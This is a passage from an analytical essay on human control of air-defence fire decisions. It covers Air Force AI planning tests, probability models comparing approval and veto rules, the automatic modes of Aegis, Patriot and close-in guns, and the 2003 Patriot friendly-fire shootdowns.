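Most errors in these tests were plans that would not work, rather than shots at the wrong aircraft. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. In the third sprint, staff scored plans on whether they were "viable and tactically valid". The simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers entered it by hand as airfield closures and delays. The 97% may therefore reflect a test with fewer chances to make the kind of mistake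 Claude described.

The organization running the program also measured and reported the results. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, collected the data in the second sprint, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Program officers and military public affairs staff announced the findings. Internal evaluation is normal in a development project, but it provides weaker evidence than an outside evaluation with a published scoring method.

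The headline speeds also depend on what one counts. In the second sprint, the AI produced its batch of plans in 1/120 of the time humans took, and because its batch was larger, it produced plans at 400 times the human rate. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave a lower figure for the 2025 tests, 16 times as fast.

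In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the third sprint. The organizers deliberately put people under stress with unfamiliar problems, and some participants were junior. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the whole briefing package so that its software could read it. The 97% is the result for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human performance in general. Making a plan was also only one of 13 steps toward carrying it out.

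The 2026 experiments have added little measurable evidence so far. In May, a captain told the Air Force that his team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Analysis of the data was still under way at the time. A further sprint followed in July. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that timed the crews' work in each run but gives no speeds or error rates.

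These results don't measure how long a person needs to approve a shot at an incoming missile. Nobody would have 16 minutes to do that, and the eight seconds cover writing the plans, not checking them. Checking can take longer than writing. Two companies in the second sprint each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. A person who looked at each for five seconds would need 25 minutes per problem, longer than the human crew took to write three plans. An AI tool saves an approver time if it offers a few good options, but somebody still has to trust its selection.

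### The time a group needs

With no measured distribution of approval times, a simple model can at least compare the rules. Suppose each approver answers after a random delay with a mean of 20 seconds, which lies inside Bertuccelli's range. The delay follows an exponential distribution, so many answers come quickly and a few take very long. The shot is a good one, everyone who answers says yes, and the approvers act independently. The chance that a given person has answered within t seconds is

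p = 1 − e^(−t/20)

In the ship example, the time budget is 12 seconds against the faster missile and 57 seconds against the slower one. For 12 seconds, p = 1 − e^(−0.6) = 0.451. For 57 seconds, p = 1 − e^(−2.85) = 0.942.

If any two of three people can approve a shot, it can be approved once two or all three have answered. If p is the chance that one person has answered in the time available, the chance of approval is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which for 12 seconds is 0.335 + 0.092 = 0.427. If all three must answer, the chance is p³, or 0.092.

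For a chain, with x = t/20, the chance of getting three answers in a row within t seconds is

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

For 12 seconds, the result is 1 − 0.549 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.18), or about 0.023. The terms in brackets cover the cases in which time runs out after zero, one or two answers.

| Who must approve | Average wait | Done within 12 s | Done within 57 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 20 s | 45% | 94% |
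| Any two of three | 17 s | 43% | 99% |
| Both of two | 30 s | 20% | 89% |
| All three, at the same time | 37 s | 9% | 84% |
| Chain of three | 60 s | 2% | 54% |

A two-of-three vote is on average faster than waiting for one named person, because the group doesn't have to wait for its slowest member. With 57 seconds available, the named person fails to answer in time in about 6% of attacks and the group in 1%. With 12 seconds, the named person is slightly more likely than the group to answer in time.

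One person and a two-of-three rule are equally likely to have finished by the median response time, when half of all individuals have answered, here about 14 seconds. This holds for any pattern of delays if the three people are equally fast and independent. The two-of-three rule is more likely to finish in time if the limit is longer than the median, and one person is more likely to if it is shorter.

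Letting any one of the three approve would be faster still, with an 83% chance of an answer within 12 seconds. But it would let the most easily fooled of the three order a shot. If each wrongly accepts one bad shot in ten, as assumed earlier, at least one of the three would accept a bad shot 27% of the time.

The chain fails first as time gets short. Even with 57 seconds, it doesn't finish in nearly half of the engagements. It would need about 106 seconds for a 90% chance of finishing, compared with 46 for one person and 33 for two of three people.

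### What the simple model leaves out

People cannot answer instantly, but the exponential model gives each person a 5% chance of answering within a second. If everyone instead needs at least 5 seconds to read the display, followed by a random delay averaging 15 seconds, the mean is still 20 seconds. But the chance of finishing within 12 seconds falls to 37% for one person, 31% for any two of three and 5% for all three. It falls to zero for the chain, because three people reading the display in turn need at least 15 seconds.

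With 57 seconds available, the minimum time matters much less, but handovers reduce the chain's chance of finishing in time from 53% to 36% if each of the two calls between approvers takes 5 seconds. Repeating a track number or explaining which aircraft is meant could easily take that long.

Approvers may also be unreachable. The table shows how two kinds of failure affect the 57-second case. In the first, each approver is out of contact in 10% of attacks, independently of the others. In the second, a single fault, such as a jammed network, cuts off all of them in the same 10% of attacks. The 10% is illustrative, and the delays come from the original model.

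| Who must approve | No failures | Each fails separately | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| Any two of three | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| All three, at the same time | 84% | 61% | 75% |
| Chain of three | 54% | 40% | 49% |

When people fail independently, the two-of-three rule does best because it can still produce a decision after losing one person. A fault that affects everyone at once cuts its lead over a single person by more than half. The rules that need all three people do better with a common fault than with independent failures, because the failures then happen together in the same attacks rather than being spread across more of them.

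Delays can be linked in the same way even when every call gets through. An ambiguous target or a raid that keeps everyone busy slows all the approvers. In the extreme case, all three take the same time on any given shot, and a two-of-three vote finishes no sooner than one person would. Three officers in one room watching one confusing track are probably closer to this case than to having independent delays, so the advantage in the first table is best read as an upper limit.

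### Several people looking at the same false track

Shared information harms accuracy more than speed. In the earlier example, where people judged independently, requiring two of three to approve cut the share of bad shots accepted from 10% to 2.8%, and requiring all three cut it to 0.1%. Suppose instead that half of each person's errors come from a shared display. In 5% of the cases where firing would be wrong, the screen shows a false track so convincing that everyone accepts it. In the other 95%, each person errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps the individual error rate at 10%.

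When the same convincing track can mislead all three people, a two-of-three vote accepts 5.8% of bad shots, twice as many as with independent judgment. Requiring all three to agree lowers the rate to 5.0%, but that is fifty times the rate with independent judgment. Adding more people can't reduce it further because they all see the same track, and each addition still adds delay.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) provides the best direct evidence that a second person may add little. The experiment compared people working alone with two-person crews in a simulated flight task. Crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Approvers who have only the false track are in a worse position, because the crews had accurate instruments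 they could have used.

Giving the second approver a different source of information would help more than adding a third person. Suppose one approver watches the battery's radar and the other watches a separate sensor, such as a camera or a second radar in another place. Suppose also that each display is convincingly wrong for 5% of bad shots, and that when one is wrong, the other shows the same error only 10% of the time. If both approvers must agree, they would accept about 1.2% of bad shots, compared with 5.3% if they shared one display. Separate sources would therefore prevent about three-quarters of those mistakes.

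A rule that requires a second source to confirm the target gives more protection when the two sources are more independent. A headquarters that receives a copy of the battery's track over the data link adds almost nothing, even if it is hundreds of kilometers away. A civilian flight plan or a report from a pilot who can see the object could expose a false identification that further study of the radar track would not. The second source may also fail to detect a real missile, and the rule would then block a justified shot.

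The information also has to reach the approvers while they are deciding. If both sources appear on their screens at the same moment, the second adds only the time it takes to look at it. But if the battery has to call another unit and ask what its radar shows, the call adds another step, and with 12 seconds available the answer will usually come too late.

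## How Aegis, Patriot and close-in guns are set to fire

When a crew has only 12 seconds, it can save time by making part of the decision before the target appears. It can set Aegis, Patriot and the fast-firing guns on warships either to leave the decision to fire with a person or to pass it to the computer. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, and that less human involvement may be more appropriate in some defensive systems. It gave the Phalanx gun, Aegis and Patriot as examples.

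### Aegis and its stored rules

According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the U.S. Navy started developing a computerized command system for its task forces in 1956, modeled on a larger air defense network called SAGE. SAGE operators at first ordered each defense to engage, but the network could later send target updates to the weapons with nobody in between.

Aegis first went to sea on a cruiser in the 1980s. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, one part of the system merges data from several sensors into a single track. Operators then select a weapon, and another part of the system calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet the target. If speed is essential, Aegis automates "critical tasks" and can respond within seconds.

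Watts and Bode report in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) that Aegis can run in automatic mode against cruise missiles. Their entry on Aegis does not describe any settings between operator control and automatic mode, or identify who on the ship may change them.

Crews can adjust what the computer does through doctrine statements, which are stored if-then rules for handling tracks with given features. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for manuals on ship combat systems in general, requires manuals to explain how people enter doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats."

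Under one invented rule, the system fires at any track that is faster than 250 m/s, is lower than 100 meters, is on a bearing between 040° and 110° from the ship, and has not answered an IFF query. The table applies the rule to five invented tracks.

| Track | Speed | Altitude | Bearing | IFF reply | Computer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 5 m | 075° | No | Fires |
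| Airliner after takeoff | 130 m/s | 2,000 m | 080° | Yes | Holds fire |
| Friendly fighter with a broken transponder | 280 m/s | 80 m | 090° | No | Fires |
| Anti-ship missile from another direction | 300 m/s | 5 m | 200° | No | Holds fire |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s | 60 m | 070° | No | Holds fire |

The computer follows the rule correctly each time, but three of the five results are bad for the ship or its friends. Changing the rule to fix one of them creates other problems. If the rule covers all bearings, the ship fires at the second missile, but friendly aircraft are at risk in every direction. If the minimum speed drops to 40 m/s, the ship fires at the drone but may also fire at helicopters. If the maximum altitude drops to 50 meters, the ship doesn't fire at the fighter, but it also doesn't fire at a missile cruising at 70 meters until the missile descends below 50.

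The rule also uses recorded values, which can be wrong. If the radar's measurement of a target's elevation angle is off by 0.2° at a distance of 20 km, the recorded altitude is off by about 70 meters. A friendly aircraft flying at 150 meters could then be recorded at 80 meters and meet the altitude condition.

The second half of the rule sets the action the system takes, and therefore how much is left for people to do. The same four conditions could trigger an alarm, prepare a shot for approval, or fire the weapon. In the earlier ship example, an operator could usually approve a prepared shot at the slower missile in time, but the case for automatic fire is much stronger against the faster one.

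Published descriptions of Aegis can go out of date quickly. The Navy used to develop an upgrade every five or six years and install it only on new ships and ships in midlife refit. It now aims to update all ships that use the newer software every four years. Watts and Bode could not tell from open sources whether the more frequent updates have led to more automation. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that a destroyer with a recent version, Baseline 10.0, took part in a live-fire test against both aircraft-type and ballistic threats in March 2024. The Navy expected to keep assessing that version through fiscal year 2028.

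### Patriot's two modes

According to Hawley, Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a small step from its predecessor, Hawk, with more computer help for the crew. The automatic mode was a much bigger change, and Hawley's main complaint is that it is nearly all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence how the computer chooses and engages targets. CSIS's description of Patriot as nearly autonomous, with a person needed just for the final launch decision, fits only the semi-automatic mode.

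Hawley once asked an engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors where the automatic logic came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to begin, its computers ran most of the battle. The evidence for this is Hawley's memory of one conversation, although he was working on Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984.

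He thinks the logic suited Safeguard because that system was supposed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk of a mistaken shot was acceptable. Patriot works in lower airspace, where there are more kinds of aircraft and more ways to misidentify them.

The risk of mislabeling a friendly aircraft as a target depends on how many are nearby. If the software mislabels one in 10,000, a battery that tracks 500 friendly flights a day would make this mistake about once every 20 days. A system aimed at targets at the edge of space would not make it, because no friendly aircraft fly there.

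The cost of a mistake also differs. If p is the probability that a track is hostile, firing makes sense when

p × (harm from letting a hostile target through) > (1 − p) × (harm from a mistaken shot)

If letting a nuclear warhead through is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken shot, the defender should fire at anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a warhead. If the two harms are equal, the defender should fire only when the chance is above 50%. Firing on weak evidence may therefore be right for Safeguard but dangerous for Patriot.

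### Missiles on automatic, aircraft by hand

When the Army fielded Patriot, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Some officers had wanted it to be the normal mode, but the early studies Hawley worked on found it unsuitable against aircraft. He calls the software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The mode stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

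The case for automatic mode grew stronger from 1988, as the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to approve each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, a separate automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles was in use by 2003, so a battery could fire automatically at them without doing the same for every aircraft.

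The earlier estimates support Hawley on timing only in some cases. A battery relying on its own radar has too little time to check a track carefully, but if it gets early warning of the launch, time alone does not rule out semi-automatic mode. His point about complexity still applies, because a person might approve the shot while the computer handles the steps before and after it.

Treating the two kinds of target separately also depends on the computer classifying them correctly. If it labels an aircraft or a false radar echo as a ballistic missile, the automatic setting applies to that track. Such misclassification was part of what went wrong in Iraq in 2003. By then commanders had left Patriot in automatic mode but added a block by putting the launchers on standby, so that they could not fire.

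After the war, the Army added more oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions and began teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer. CSIS describes a control-station upgrade from 2019 with new consoles, better IFF equipment, and a link that lets the battery use targeting data from other sensors. That data could let the crew independently check a doubtful track, or it could just let the battery fire at targets its own radar cannot see.

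### Guns for the last few kilometers

A close-in gun fires at missiles that have passed a ship's other defenses. Phalanx, the most familiar American example, combines a 20-millimeter gun with its own search and tracking radars. It can detect a target, classify it as a threat, fire, check whether the target was destroyed and move to the next. Watts and Bode report that crews can operate it manually or automatically, and that automatic mode is for threats that leave too little time to deliberate.

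In one description they cite, the search radar detects the missile at 10 miles, the fire-control radar locks on at 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. If these are land miles, the times for the two missiles in the earlier ship example are as follows.

| Stage | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to opening fire | 43 s | 14 s |
| From radar lock to opening fire | 16 s | 5 s |
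| From opening fire to reaching the ship | 11 s | 4 s |

A person may have time to approve a shot at the slower missile if they start deciding as soon as the search radar finds it. If they wait for the radar lock, they are much less likely to approve the shot in time, and against the faster missile they hardly have time to read the display.

Phalanx has a manual override, but countries describe its use differently. In 2014 a member of the House of Lords said that Phalanx could find targets by itself in British operations but that a person had to authorize the weapon's release, according to Bode and Watts's study accompanying the catalogue. The statement does not make clear whether that person had to approve every target, which would be a check on each shot, or turn on automatic fire for a period, which would be closer to pre-authorization.

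Automatic fire has also gone wrong in combat. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett malfunctioned in automatic mode while being used to defend the battleship Missouri from Iraqi missiles.

Goalkeeper, a Dutch system, has a larger gun that fires 4,200 rounds a minute. Its manufacturer, Thales, describes the whole process as automatic, including the choice of the next target. The catalogue lists a response time of 5 to 6 seconds and a range of 2 km. In 6 seconds, a 300 m/s missile travels 1.8 km and a 900 m/s missile travels 5.4 km. Goalkeeper must therefore detect the faster missile at least 7.4 km away to start firing at its full 2 km range.

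A Dutch upgrade that completed sea trials in 2018 made Goalkeeper faster at detecting and switching between targets, and reportedly let operators track and engage fast boats by hand. Similarly, a 1999 version of Phalanx has control stations where people can look at helicopters and small boats before firing. These targets are slower than missiles and harder to identify by speed alone, so a person has more time and can help more with identifying them.

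### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome defends towns and military sites against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its software predicts where each rocket will land and saves interceptors for the ones heading toward populated areas. So before anyone considers firing, the computer has decided which rockets to ignore.

Ignoring air resistance, a rocket fired at 45° takes √(2R/g) seconds to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Rockets fired from 4 to 70 km away, the distances listed for an American version of Iron Dome, would be in the air for about 29 seconds to 2 minutes. Detection, prediction and the interceptor's flight must all happen within that time. Filtering out rockets that pose no threat saves ammunition and also helps the operators. If only 10 of 40 rockets threaten a town, a person checking them one at a time has four times as long for each.

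Descriptions of these systems leave some uncertainty about the human role. Bode and Watts cite a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on systems including Phalanx and Iron Dome, which found that any person involved had only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They also cite the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons but considered Iron Dome's human override and narrow range of targets acceptable. Iron Dome's naval version can fire automatically or semi-automatically.

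Arrow, Israel's longer-range defense against ballistic missiles, also has manual and automatic modes, according to its manufacturer. Early press reports contrasted it with Patriot because Israeli officers decided when to launch Arrow. A longer-range system can detect its target earlier, which makes it easier to leave the launch decision to officers.

### What the catalogue can show

The catalogue covers 28 systems: 11 close-in weapons, 11 that defend a wider area, and 6 against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts wanted examples of all three types, from the leading producers and from the 1970s onward. They also included Phalanx and Iron Dome because others had called them unproblematic, and Aegis, Buk and Tor because each had shot down an airliner. This is a good way to choose case studies, but it does not produce a representative sample.

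Each entry gives a system's users, history, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions. The entries mostly quote or summarize other sources on automation, and the researchers say that they "describe rather than code" it. When they can find the figures, they also record the system's response time in automatic mode and how many targets it can track or engage at once. They use both as rough signs of how much control people still have.

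The study's clearest finding is that several close-in systems respond in about six seconds. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can think seriously about a target and stop the shot in that time. They say that even a formal approval can then become a time-limited veto in practice. They are right to warn that an approval may involve little thought, but a system that requires approval, unlike one that only allows a veto, still won't fire if nobody responds.

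The machine can react in six seconds, but people may have much longer to decide. Suppose Goalkeeper detected a missile at 16 km, about the distance given for Phalanx, and had to open fire at 2 km. After allowing 6 seconds for the machine to react, the crew would have about 41 seconds to judge a 300 m/s missile and 10 seconds to judge one at 900 m/s. A short reaction time is a reason to worry about human control only when the target appears late or the crew has set the gun to fire as soon as it can.

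Some of the study's entries are weaker evidence than its conclusions suggest. Watts and Bode infer that the operator of the French Crotale system has only a time-limited veto. But the description they quote covers the steps from detection to tracking and does not specify who fires, and the override it mentions is for choosing a different sensor. The catalogue lists a six-second response for the British Rapier but also describes a soldier following the target with a joystick, so the figure may not refer to automatic fire.

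The sources include manufacturers' brochures, defense ministry fact sheets, news reports and think-tank databases. Companies have a reason to advertise fast automatic reactions, and governments worried about criticism have a reason to emphasize human control. Neither is likely to publish failed tests. Bode and Watts acknowledge these problems and call their entries indicative. They also point out that secret rules of engagement may forbid crews from using an automatic mode advertised in a brochure.

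The catalogue lists no response time for Aegis or Phalanx, and for Patriot it only quotes NATO's phrase "short response time". Its Patriot entry relies heavily on Hawley, so the entry does not independently confirm his account. The catalogue is good evidence that automatic modes are widespread, but much weaker evidence of how often crews use them or how much control people have lost over time.

### Who must act, and who can stop the shot

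The table below counts the people involved at the time of the shot. It leaves out anyone who earlier wrote a rule, switched on automatic mode or gave general permission. Where public accounts establish only a minimum, the table gives the minimum.

| System and setting | Who must act for a shot | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, weapon selected by operators | At least one operator | At least that operator, by not acting |
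| Aegis, automatic | Nobody | Number not given in the catalogue |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Two: the officer approves and the assistant launches | Either of the two before launch; an operator can also abort in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | Nobody | At least one operator, before launch or in flight |
| Phalanx, automatic | Nobody | At least one person, using the override |
| Phalanx, manual | At least one person | At least that person, by not firing |
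| Goalkeeper, automatic | Nobody | Number not given in the catalogue |
| Iron Dome, when a person accepts the plan | At least one person | At least that person |

None of these arrangements is a vote, and only Patriot's semi-automatic mode clearly needs two people.

Letting several people veto a shot is like requiring all of them to agree, except that silence counts as a yes. The difference is large when time is short. This example uses the earlier model, in which each person needs 20 seconds on average and judges one shot in ten wrongly, and gives everyone 12 seconds. For simplicity, it assumes that people decide independently and that anyone who hasn't finished does nothing.

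| Rule | Good shots that go ahead | Bad shots that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person must approve | 41% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| One person may veto | 95% | 59% |
| Any of three may veto | 87% | 21% |

When time runs out, the main problem under an approval rule is that good shots aren't fired, while under a veto rule it is that bad shots are. Giving more people a veto stops more of the bad shots but also blocks a modest number of good ones, whereas requiring more approvals makes it almost impossible to fire in time.

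If a Patriot operator can also abort the shot during the interceptor's 14 seconds of flight in the earlier example, one person fails to stop 35% of bad shots, down from 59%. These figures probably overstate how well vetoes work. Hawley doubts how well people supervise a machine they trust, and all three people may be watching the same false track.

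## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft

Within a two-week span of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado bomber and an American F/A-18 fighter, killing three people, and an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar. The inquiries produced an unusually detailed public record of how crews and their superiors used the seconds available to them.

### The Tornado: a crew with almost nobody to ask

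The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The main public source is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. It gives the time of the shootdown as 23:48 on March 22, which was 02:48 on March 23 in Kuwait, so both dates appear in later accounts. The pilot had just begun descending when the interceptor struck at about 18,000 feet. He and the navigator died instantly.

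The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. Patriot's computer identifies such missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The computer's criteria covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed.

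Both the Patriot battery and the Tornado had problems with IFF. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission.

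The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, and it counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. Loading those codes would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked, and it would not have worked if the power failure disabled the whole set.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and it could not see the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without direct links to headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The Board attributed the misclassification to the broad criteria, although FlightGlobal reported that autonomous operation caused it. The Board did conclude that a fuller air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly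 aircraft with a broken transponder.

The accounts leave the battery's mode unclear. In the British account, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and he describes the remedy adopted afterward as a way to let batteries stay in that mode. If this battery was in automatic mode, the crew's only decision was whether to stop the shot.

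They also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, his Army Research Laboratory review of human-factors work on the system, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since the computer labeled it a missile, but neither source explains how it arrived at its number.

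The crew could reach battalion only through the neighboring battery, so a question and its answer required four messages. If each message took 5 seconds and the officer at battalion needed 20 seconds to check, the answer would have come after 40 seconds, which is soon enough if the crew had a minute to decide but too late if they had 10 seconds. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, considered the relay too slow for battalion to have cleared the aircraft in time.

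The false label also made the time to check seem much shorter than it was, which gave a crew that believed the label reason to hurry. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) puts the aircraft about 16 miles (26 km), or a minute's flying time, from the battery when the interceptor hit it. Covering that distance in a minute would require a speed of 430 m/s, which is implausibly fast for an aircraft coming in to land. At 250 m/s, it would have needed more than 100 seconds. A missile at 900 m/s would have needed 29.

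The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. A delay might therefore have saved the aircraft even if no second person had reviewed the decision to fire. If the track had been a real missile, the same delay could have allowed it to destroy the battery's radar.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the missing links, and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004),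 a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### The F-16 that fired first

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to Central Command's first account, reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Here the pilot misidentified a friendly system, and he could act alone. IFF was little help to him because it lets a battery identify an aircraft but does not let a pilot identify the radar tracking him.

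The accounts differ on what the battery was doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. In Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), a defense official says the crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. This better-sourced explanation is consistent with the crew having been at their posts. None of these accounts gives the battery's IFF reading or the number of seconds the pilot had.

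Pilots could object when a Patriot battery locked onto them, but the process was slow. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history by Lambeth in which pilots maneuvered hard, dropped chaff to confuse the radar and called the AWACS radar planes to ask them to make the battery break its lock. The request had to go through the AWACS plane to reach the battery, while the pilot believed a missile might already be coming.

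The strike also suggests what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was trying to prevent. A real anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot radar and killed nobody. The damage could still have been serious, because a battery without its radar cannot protect anyone from ballistic missiles. But according to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, so any shot at a supposed Iraqi one was a mistake.

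### A second look that became an order to fire

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before the system could fire. A different switch determined what happened when someone returned the launchers to ready.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
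| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if a person approves |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires at a qualifying track unless a person stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, someone must still decide to fire after the launchers are made ready, but in automatic mode no further human action is needed. An order to ready the launchers can therefore cause one battery to fire while another only prepares to.

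On April 2, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Other records, such as Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, give 00:45 on April 3 local time, and the time difference probably explains the two dates here too. The sequence below combines Hawley's account with Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

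1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, the Information Coordination Center.
2. The center labeled the track a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile too. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were protecting.
4. The matching reports made the crews and the center more confident that they were all seeing the same missile.
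5. The tactical director at the center gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare.
6. The batteries under him were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, and two interceptors took off.
7. In Hawley's account there was no missile. An interceptor's seeker searched for one and found the F/A-18 flown by Lt. Nathan White, who was killed.

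Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The Washington Post reports more simply that the center ordered two missiles launched. According to the summary quoted by NBC News, the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's version better, but it does not establish what the director meant.

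The cause of the false track is also in dispute. According to reports of Central Command's summary, the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and thinks White was simply in the wrong place. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, offers a possible link between the two explanations in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suggests that batteries close together picked up each other's radar signals, and that their computers then matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft nearby.

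The remedy depends on the explanation. If the computer misread an echo from White's aircraft, better identification might have saved him. If the track was false, his transponder could have worked perfectly without correcting it.

#### The chance to abort

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, concluding that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. Central Command later decided that nobody should be disciplined, so the recommendation was apparently not followed.

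The time available supports Hawley. According to White's father, White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch and died six seconds later (UPI, 2003). NBC News, also citing the father, reports less than ten seconds. The interceptors had been in the air a little longer, since White had to see them and report them.

In the earlier model, where a person takes 20 seconds on average to decide, the chance of deciding within 6 seconds is 26%, and within 10 seconds, 39%. If everyone needs at least 5 seconds to read the display, the chances fall to 6% and 28%. The director also had to realize that his own order had caused a launch he had not intended.

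#### Three agreements and one mistake

Two batteries and a command post all accepted the track as a hostile missile. A vote among them would have approved the shot under either a two-of-three rule or a unanimous one. In the earlier examples, the protection from such rules depended on people judging independently.

The three groups did not judge the track independently. The center had the first battery's report before it labeled the track, and each later report reinforced the others. If Postol is right about interference, the radars may also have shared a technical fault, and the second battery's confirmation may have partly repeated the original error.

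The table compares the three incidents. "Not reported" refers to the accounts above.

| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Computer labeled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile | Pilot took a Patriot radar for an enemy one | Batteries and center accepted a false ballistic missile track |
| IFF | Aircraft did not answer Mode 4; battery had no Mode 1 codes | Not reported | Not reported |
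| Patriot's mode | Disputed | Automatic in one unsourced account | Automatic for ballistic missiles |
| Communications | Radio relay through another battery | Not reported | Batteries in contact with the center |
| People who judged the target | One battery crew | One pilot | Crews of two batteries and the center |
| Time | About 1 min, or under 10 s | Not reported | 6 to 10 s from the pilot's warning to impact |

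Better communications would probably have helped in the Tornado case, but in the F/A-18 case communications spread the mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed different information, which a link to a headquarters that saw only the same false track would not have provided.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

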